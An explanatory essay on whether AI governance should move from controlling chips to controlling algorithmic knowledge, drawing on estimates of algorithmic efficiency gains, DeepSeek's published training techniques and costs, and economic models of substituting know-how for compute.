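# Should AI governance move from controlling chips to controlling algorithmic knowledge?

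## Why falling compute needs raise the question of controlling knowledge

Since 2022, much of AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company rules that people use to try to steer the development and use of AI, has worked through hardware. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers who train models with very large amounts of computation. Both policies rest on the fact that the most capable models of any year need enormous computing power. But reproducing a given ability takes less computation each year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Some people therefore ask whether governments and laboratories should put more effort into guarding the knowledge that lets developers train models with less computation: the methods, the finished models and the research.

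Current AI models are neural networks, which are in practice very long lists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on its data, and anyone who has the finished weights can run and modify the model. Training has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratories that do such runs, and their best models, are called the frontier.

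### Chips as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through compute. Compute is detectable, since a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold. It is also quantifiable, so legislators can set numerical thresholds in law. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the design of advanced AI chips, their fabrication, and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

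Existing rules use these properties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The American export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 require a licence before chips above certain performance levels go to China. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, which they cannot independently check, and that export controls alone do not let anyone verify where a chip ends up after the sale.

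### How fast compute needs fall

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a model gains per unit of compute. It doubles when half the compute gives the same result. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in last year's terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better chips, larger spending and better algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year, and considers this estimate conservative.

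Most published estimates of the algorithmic part fall between about 3-fold and 60-fold a year, though one that holds training data and model size fixed is only 1.6-fold. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they measure.

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stages, called post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at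 length.

Because any single test soon becomes too easy, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability. They then fitted the relation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is ability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). Their values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k* give roughly 6× a year. This estimate is uncertain because *k* is in an exponent and they could estimate it from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The oldest two families imply 4× or 5× a year and the newest implies 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

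The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose researchers also draft proposals for halting frontier development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the least compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median estimate is 16× a year, and a weighted average gives about 60×. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, though it wrote much longer answers and so cost more to run.

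The 60× figure depends heavily on one score level, for which the fitted line in the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* falls by a factor of nearly 30,000 a year. Without that level, the weighted average from the post's own table is about 25×. One commenter criticized the method, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained towards the benchmarks, but agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. The author's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

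Ho reviewed most of this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. He called it shoddy and estimated about 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimates are also not fully independent, since Ho co-wrote two of the studies and MIRI's post relies on Epoch AI's compute figures. At the low end, Gundlach finds only about 1.6× a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when the training data and model size stay fixed.

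The compute needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years after its training illustrates how large these differences are.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Compute to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 study of 231 models | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
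| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on combined benchmarks | 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 2.8 × 10²² |

If the compute needed to match that model falls 3× a year, it drops below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months. At 6× a year this takes about 15 months, and at 60× about seven. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but each reduction also covers more training runs that nobody was worried about.

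These rates are not guaranteed to hold, and they all describe levels of ability that an earlier model had already reached. Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a smaller model on the earlier model's outputs (distillation) and know the goal is attainable. Neither helps a laboratory trying to do something for the first time. Compounding the rates over longer periods also gives odd results. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient, which is hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

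Experiments give a more serious reason for caution. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs side by side at small scale. The 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, but they could account for less than 100× at low compute, even after adding innovations from the literature that they had not tested. Most of the rest seems to appear only as training runs grow. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM design it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes, the move to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data, produced 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). *Efficiency vs Capability in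 the Intelligence Explosion* puts the part that does not depend on scale at about 2.6× over the whole period, or about 9% a year.

If that is right, someone with a small, unwatched cluster gains far less from published methods than the headline rates suggest, and the 2.8 × 10²² in the table is nearly useless as a forecast. I would not rely too heavily on that argument, though.

The conclusions extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, from about 10¹⁸ FLOP to as much as 10²³. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, which the experiments did not test. Models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

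### What could be restricted instead

If chips become a less effective means of control, governments and laboratories could try to control three other things: techniques, model weights and research findings. Techniques are the architectures, training methods, data preparation methods and code that raise efficiency. Model weights are the finished product. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), the leading open models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Research findings are results that help other people decide where to look. For example, the rule for balancing model size against data fits in a sentence (increase both in equal proportion), and any laboratory with enough compute could apply it at once.

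A company can release a model's weights but keep its training recipe private, or publish a finding without releasing the code. Limits on weights mostly affect the few organisations that can train strong models. Limits on findings also affect universities and anyone else whose work consists of publishing, so they do the most harm to open science.

A chip can be in only one place at a time, but Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous goods, which means that one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's. Making another copy also costs almost nothing. A government can in principle find and seize chips, but no one can recall data, algorithms or model weights once they have spread. Barnett argues that even when a developer deletes an unreleased model, other states may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone.

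Secrecy can also fail because another group discovers the withheld result independently, a problem that hardware controls mostly do not have. This is always possible because competing laboratories work on the same problems using much the same published literature, and news that a technique works can be enough to make others look for it. Withholding a technique therefore delays its use by others, but the length of the delay depends on how many capable groups are already working on similar problems, which the group keeping the secret usually cannot observe.

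Tacit knowledge, by contrast, can be harder to spread, because people learn it from one another and through practice, and nobody can fully write it down. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many software changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Knowing which ones will work at large scale takes expensive experiments and people who have run them before. But a rule that keeps a paper out of a journal doesn't stop its author from taking a job abroad. Barnett sees some advantage for enforcement in how few researchers can push the frontier forward, because a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed.

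### The two positions

Barnett makes a strong recent case for controlling more than hardware. He starts from a hypothetical international regime that bans training above a compute threshold and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. As algorithms improve, dangerous training needs less compute, so the authorities have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually such training fits on clusters too small for anyone to find, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research in addition to chip controls.

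He also concedes that such restrictions would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them about their work, but researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate, and states would find it hard to prove that they have no classified programme. If AI systems do the research, rules aimed at human researchers would lose most of their effect.

The opposing position is that governance should stay focused on hardware because it is the one input governments can physically control. This position can accommodate algorithmic progress, which Sastry and colleagues list among the limits of compute governance. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect means a given ability takes less investment, and the performance effect means a given investment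 buys more ability. Small developers gain from the access effect, but the largest spenders use the performance effect to move further ahead, so they usually encounter new dangerous abilities first. Overseeing those few companies gives governments time to prepare defences before the abilities spread, and limiting access to compute can give them more time.

Controlling knowledge would also change who bears the burden. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of any controls, so a typical university group would rarely encounter them, but a rule about publishing would apply to that group directly.

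Chip controls also face time pressure, however. The manufacturing concentration that makes chips governable may not last, and Ansari cites estimates that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Much of the disagreement depends on an explicit assumption in Heim and Pilz's model that every developer gets the same efficiency improvements. Successful secrecy would make this assumption false, because leaders would keep the performance effect while followers got the access effect late or only in part. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that private innovations could considerably slow smaller developers' catch-up, but expects them to close the gap in the long run as long as some shared progress continues. Anyone arguing for restricting knowledge is therefore arguing for delay, and needs to explain how long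 the delay would last and what governments would do with it.

The answer also depends on whether know-how can substitute for missing chips or mainly makes a developer's existing chips more productive, which economists have begun to estimate. A good deal of the relevant know-how is already public, and some of it comes from laboratories that American rules on publication would not reach. China's DeepSeek, for example, described in detail how it trained its V3 and R1 models at low cost.

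## DeepSeek V3 and R1: published techniques that cut the cost of training

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the investment firm High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. It published the weights of both models and papers explaining how it built them. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, and the company put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. Many investors concluded that AI developers would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*.

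### What each technique saves

V3's largest saving in training comes from its mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter (or weight) helps process every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most of V3's layers instead each contain 256 small sub-networks called experts. A routing function sends each token to the eight experts that score highest for it, and one shared expert processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters work on any given token.

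*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion, about 10 times as many, and Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5-72B needs 394 billion, about 1.6 times as many. At DeepSeek's rate, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training data required about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Llama's rate, the same data would have required 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between the two.

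In mixture-of-experts models, the router can come to favour a few experts and leave the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's router instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts receive a token but not how much their output counts.

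Multi-head latent attention saves memory, mostly when the model is running. To produce a new token, a language model uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and the values, which it keeps in a cache to avoid recomputing them. V3 instead stores a much shorter vector **c** = *W***h** for each token, where **h** is the token's internal representation and *W* is a matrix learned in training. Two more matrices expand **c** back into keys and values when needed. V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, against 327 KB for Qwen2.5-72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 9 GB for V3 and 66 GB for Llama. The models also differ in size, so latent attention doesn't explain all of the gap.

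V3 used low-precision training, doing most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers where developers more often use 16-bit ones. This halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, one unusually large value forces the software to scale down the values grouped with it until they lose detail. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling numbers in small groups, for example 128 at a time. Its chips also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the partial sums into 32-bit registers at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

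Some of the engineering was a response to US export rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Zhao and colleagues report that the links between H800s in the same server run at 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between chips, and without countermeasures V3 would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips calculate while data are in transit.

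R1 adds a training stage that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers had often taught models to reason by training them to imitate human-written solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped this step for a first model, R1-Zero. They gave V3's base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format but not for the reasoning that led to them.

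Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. If four of the sixteen answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and compute. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

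R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on curated examples, beginning with a few thousand readable ones. A later round used about 800,000 samples, including R1's own best answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Even R1-Zero did not learn to reason from nothing, because its base model had been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics from the web, including answers written by OpenAI's models.

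This kind of training requires the model to generate huge numbers of long answers, and Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck. Techniques that make V3 cheaper to run therefore also make R1 cheaper to train.

### What the $6 million covers

DeepSeek has published GPU-hours for each stage of both models. It converts them to dollars by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 per hour.

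| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, finishing pre-training in under two months, and used 512 for R1's reinforcement learning. The rent is notional, since DeepSeek used its own cluster. The figures also leave out staff, failed attempts and, in the words of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation tests a design by changing or removing one part of it.) The final run never had to go back to an earlier saved state, so any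 failures happened before the count began.

DeepSeek has given no total for the computation its experiments used, but the published details give some idea of its size. One trial of 8-bit training ran a model about as large as the earlier DeepSeek-V2, which needs 155 billion operations per token, on about a trillion tokens. That run would take roughly 4% of the operations in V3's pre-training, or 8% with the 16-bit run needed for comparison. Zhao and colleagues write that they tested every acceleration technique on small models before using it at full scale, so the experiments together could easily have used as much computation as the final run.

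*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives much larger estimates of about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's spending on servers and $944 million for the cost of operating them. DeepSeek has not confirmed these numbers, and they cover chips that High-Flyer also uses for trading and that DeepSeek uses to serve its customers.

Six million dollars is roughly what it would cost to repeat the run using DeepSeek's training recipe, while the SemiAnalysis figure is closer to the cost of building a company that can develop it. Publishing the recipe gives readers most of what DeepSeek learned from its experiments, although they still need engineers who can make it work. An American rule against publication would aim to keep others from making this kind of saving.

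People also disputed which chips DeepSeek had. The October 2022 controls covered the H100 and the older A100. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls began, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September acknowledges that DeepSeek used A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model. That doesn't show a breach, because DeepSeek could have bought the A100s before the controls.

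### What the result showed about chip controls

Commentators quickly drew opposite conclusions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with limited computing power. It added that overly broad controls reduce American companies' foreign sales and do little for American leadership in AI.

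On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops Claude, defended the controls in an essay titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei (2025) concluded that DeepSeek's releases did not undermine the case for restricting chips. He pointed to the steady flow of efficiency improvements across the field, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in a piece with the same title. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" at a lower cost (quoted in Kowatek, *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*), and he considered this normal progress.

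The rates of algorithmic progress from the previous section allow a rough check of whether V3 was ahead of trend. A comment on the link post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes his statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's final run cost between 3.6 and 9 times less. Over seven to ten months, progress of 3× a year would cut costs by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5, and progress of 10× a year by a factor of 3.8 to 6.8. V3 was on trend if Ho's estimate of 10× is about right, and well ahead of it if the older estimate of 3× is. The comparison is loose because it uses dollars instead of FLOP and the two companies may count different things.

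Amodei separately explained R1 by saying that developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, so several companies could train good reasoning models for a while. This would "rapidly cease to be true" as they all spent more, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek's reported figures fit his claim that the scaling had only just begun, since turning V3's base model into R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3.

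Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stronger chip controls in an op-ed a few weeks earlier, so he was not a neutral observer. But DeepSeek's own engineers supply some of the best evidence that chips mattered. Zhao and colleagues describe a network design that could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, and write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they deployed just over two thousand. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says DeepSeek's leadership openly admits that a lack of compute holds it back compared with American companies. It adds that having many chips is probably crucial for refining techniques by trial and error, even when the final run uses few.

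The papers also support Brookings' argument, but only in part. The limit of four servers per token and DualPipe make the most sense for a company with slow links between its chips. The larger savings, from mixture of experts, latent attention, 8-bit numbers and GRPO, would be worth having on any chip, even for a laboratory with unlimited H100s. Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have worked without export controls. A chip shortage could also have made the company more efficient but less advanced than it would otherwise have been, in which case both sides would be partly right.

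V3 is also a weak test of strict chip controls. According to SemiAnalysis, the H800 has the same computational power as the H100 and differs in its network bandwidth, so the rules in force when Nvidia designed it still let Chinese developers buy a very good training chip. By early 2025, the H20 was the only one of Nvidia's China-specific models they could still buy legally. The case shows that controls leave a lot of room for good engineering when they don't limit raw computing power, but it is much weaker evidence about controls that do.

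### Where the methods came from and who took them up

Much of what DeepSeek published builds on earlier open research. Google researchers described mixture-of-experts language models in 2017 and scaled them up in later papers. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and added one that processes every token. GRPO simplifies PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017. V3 also uses multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict more than one token ahead and makes generation about 1.8 times faster. DeepSeek took the idea from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues and changed the implementation. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, although Zhao and colleagues say that no open large model had used it before V3.

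DeepSeek developed latent attention and GRPO itself and published both in 2024, before V3. If the United States had banned the publication of efficiency techniques that year, the ban would have come years too late for the other two ideas, and DeepSeek would have been free to ignore it when publishing its own.

Reasoning models show another way secrecy can fail. OpenAI demonstrated the approach with its o1 model in September 2024 but kept the training method secret. About four months later, DeepSeek published a working method, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported its own reinforcement-learning approach in the same month. Neither needed OpenAI's method. Knowing that the approach worked was probably a large part of what they needed, though DeepSeek's result was not wholly independent, because V3's training data included text written by OpenAI's models.

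DeepSeek's own methods spread at different speeds. Latent attention first appeared in the V2 report of May 2024. In February 2025, within two months of V3, two groups posted papers on adding it to models built without it. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites both. The timing suggests that V3's success drew more attention to the technique than its first publication had, though two papers are a small sample. If so, a government trying to slow a technique's spread would have to worry about successful demonstrations as well as papers.

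Reinforcement learning for reasoning moved faster, but it is harder to say how much of the later work came from R1. By June 2025, researchers could cite Alibaba's QwQ-32B, an open training system called DAPO and an adaptive variant of group policy optimization, as *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) does. Some of these groups may have started before R1 appeared. DeepSeek's designs remained a reference point into 2026, when the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, on a mixture-of-experts model from the American chipmaker AMD, cited the V2, V3 and V4 reports, though the citations show only that the developers knew of the work.

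Developers could download the weights instead of training a comparable model themselves. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Zhao and colleagues mention an outside program, KTransformers, that runs the full V3 at almost 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000. DeepSeek also released six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families that it had trained on R1's outputs, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

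### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek has kept publishing its methods. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active per token) and V4-Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). Both accept texts of up to a million tokens. At that length, attention uses the most computation, and V4 reduces this by alternating between two methods. The first compresses the cache of keys and values by merging neighbouring tokens, then attends only to the most relevant entries and a small window of uncompressed recent tokens. The second compresses the cache much further and attends to all of it. For million-token texts, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor V3.2, and 10% as much cache.

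DeepSeek has also adopted methods that others published. V4 uses the Muon optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) and builds on hyper-connections, from a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues. An ordinary Transformer adds each layer's output to one running signal, whereas hyper-connections split the signal into several streams and mix them with a learned matrix. DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers made training unstable. It solved this by requiring every entry of the mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal.

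Hardware still shapes DeepSeek's designs. V4 stores its experts in a 4-bit format, but on existing chips this format has no higher peak speed than 8 bits, and DeepSeek expects the extra efficiency only from future hardware. V4 also removes the limit on how many servers a token can reach, which DeepSeek introduced to cope with the H800's slow links. At least one measure that export controls plausibly prompted was therefore temporary.

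DeepSeek also seems to have used much of its efficiency gains for larger training runs. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. If the operations per token grow in proportion to the active parameters, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as for V3 and slightly above the EU's threshold. This estimate is rough because the new attention methods change the count. Heim and Pilz's performance effect would predict such an increase, even for a company short of chips.

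DeepSeek's engineers write that V4-Pro's reasoning falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimate that they trail the frontier by about three to six months. In January 2025 Amodei put the gap at seven to ten months and expected the period in which many companies could train good reasoning models to end soon. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since DeepSeek relied on its own tests on public benchmarks and Amodei was describing a rival. Still, his prediction looks doubtful on these numbers. More than a year later, DeepSeek had not fallen further behind on reasoning tests, and on public tests of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, it ranked its model level with two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

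## Studies of whether better algorithms replace chips or depend on them

DeepSeek's papers show that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The policy implications depend on how far a developer with too few chips can get by improving its methods. If know-how can replace missing chips, a rival that obtains it can get around chip controls, and governments have a strong reason to guard it. If know-how helps only on large clusters, chip controls already limit what a rival can do with it.

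### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to describe how easily one input replaces another. It appears in the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which gives the output *F* that a producer gets from two inputs, *K* and *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*ʳ + (1 − γ)*L*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of *K*. If *K* becomes 1% cheaper relative to *L*, a cost-minimising company raises the ratio of *K* to *L* by about σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*ᵞ*L*¹⁻ᵞ.

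Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so output is also 1. The producer then gets 100 times as much *L* but no more *K*. With σ = 2, output rises to about 30, and with σ = 1 it rises to 10. With σ = 0.5 it stays just under 2, and no amount of *L* will raise it above 2, because *K* is the bottleneck.

AI laboratories combine know-how with chips to train models, and they combine researchers with chips to produce new know-how. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, can differ between the two processes.

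### A rival with a tenth of the chips

Analyses of training usually start with effective compute, the product of chips and algorithmic efficiency. This definition makes the elasticity of substitution between the two exactly 1. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips and algorithms that are a year behind, and efficiency triples every year, the rival has 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30 of the leader's effective compute. Getting the leader's algorithms would raise that to 1/10, while matching the leader's chips would raise it to 1/3, so the chips would help much more. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the rival starts at 1/100, and either the algorithms or the chips would bring it to 1/10.

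The value of know-how also depends on how far the rival's algorithms lag. If algorithms improve 3× a year, know-how is worth as much to this rival as chips once its algorithms are about 25 months behind. The break-even lag is 15 months at 6× a year and 12 months at 10×. Because published rates vary widely, so do estimates of what know-how is worth.

The multiplication also means that neither control weakens the other. Being a year behind in algorithms cuts the rival's effective compute by a factor of 3, whether it has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

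### Gains that appear only at large scale

All this assumes that a better algorithm helps every developer by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues, whose retraining experiments explained only a small part of the progress others had measured, found that this isn't true of the biggest advances.

One study describes each algorithmic advance by a function *f*(*C*). If the old method reaches some result with compute *C*, the new method reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*). An advance is scale-invariant if *f* is the same at every *C*. The researchers changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured the compute it needed to reach a fixed error. Most components reduced that compute by a factor of less than 2. The savings also overlapped. All the tested changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the individual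 savings would give 21.7.

They then trained models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see how the compute savings change with scale. Undoing four standard improvements made since 2017 hardly changed the slope, but replacing the Transformer with an LSTM did. They extrapolated the slopes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The total is about 3,360×, compared with 22,000× in the 2024 study.

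The choice of baseline matters a great deal under these conditions. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all against an ordinary Transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design saves a constant 2× over the Transformer. Since the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1× a year, the 63% implies that ten times the compute roughly doubles the saving over an LSTM. However, few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

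Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly distinguish compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimate compute savings of 20× to 50× from the Transformer and 7× to 11× from mixture of experts, and they class both as compute-dependent. They class layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady size, and rotary embeddings, which encode the position of each token, as compute-independent, with savings of about 1.7× each.

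Tests of this classification used two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of attention together made the smaller model 3.5× as efficient as the baseline and the larger one 1.8× as efficient. Sparse attention, which lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, was about half as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model and nearly matched it in the larger one.

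These results support the classification less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The supposedly compute-independent savings fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, and the compute-dependent methods never beat the baseline. The runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, a twelfth of full training, and did not include mixture of experts. Still, in both studies the Transformer was the largest advance, and its benefit grew with compute.

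Know-how is less useful to the rival in the example if its benefits shrink at smaller scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Gundlach experiments as progress of 2.5× a year at frontier scale and 1.5× at small scale. The table below applies those figures to the rival, and also shows a case where a year's progress is worth 10× to the leader but half as much at a tenth of the scale.

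| Value of one year's progress | Rival's effective compute | With the leader's know-how | With the leader's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× at every scale | 1/30 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| 10× at every scale | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 2.5× for the leader, 1.5× for the rival | 1/25 | 1/17 | 2/5 |
| 10× for the leader, 5× for the rival | 1/100 | 1/20 | 1/10 |

The third row probably understates how much know-how would help this rival, because the 1.5× comes from experiments far smaller than a tenth of a frontier run. In the last row, chips are worth twice as much as know-how even though progress is very fast.

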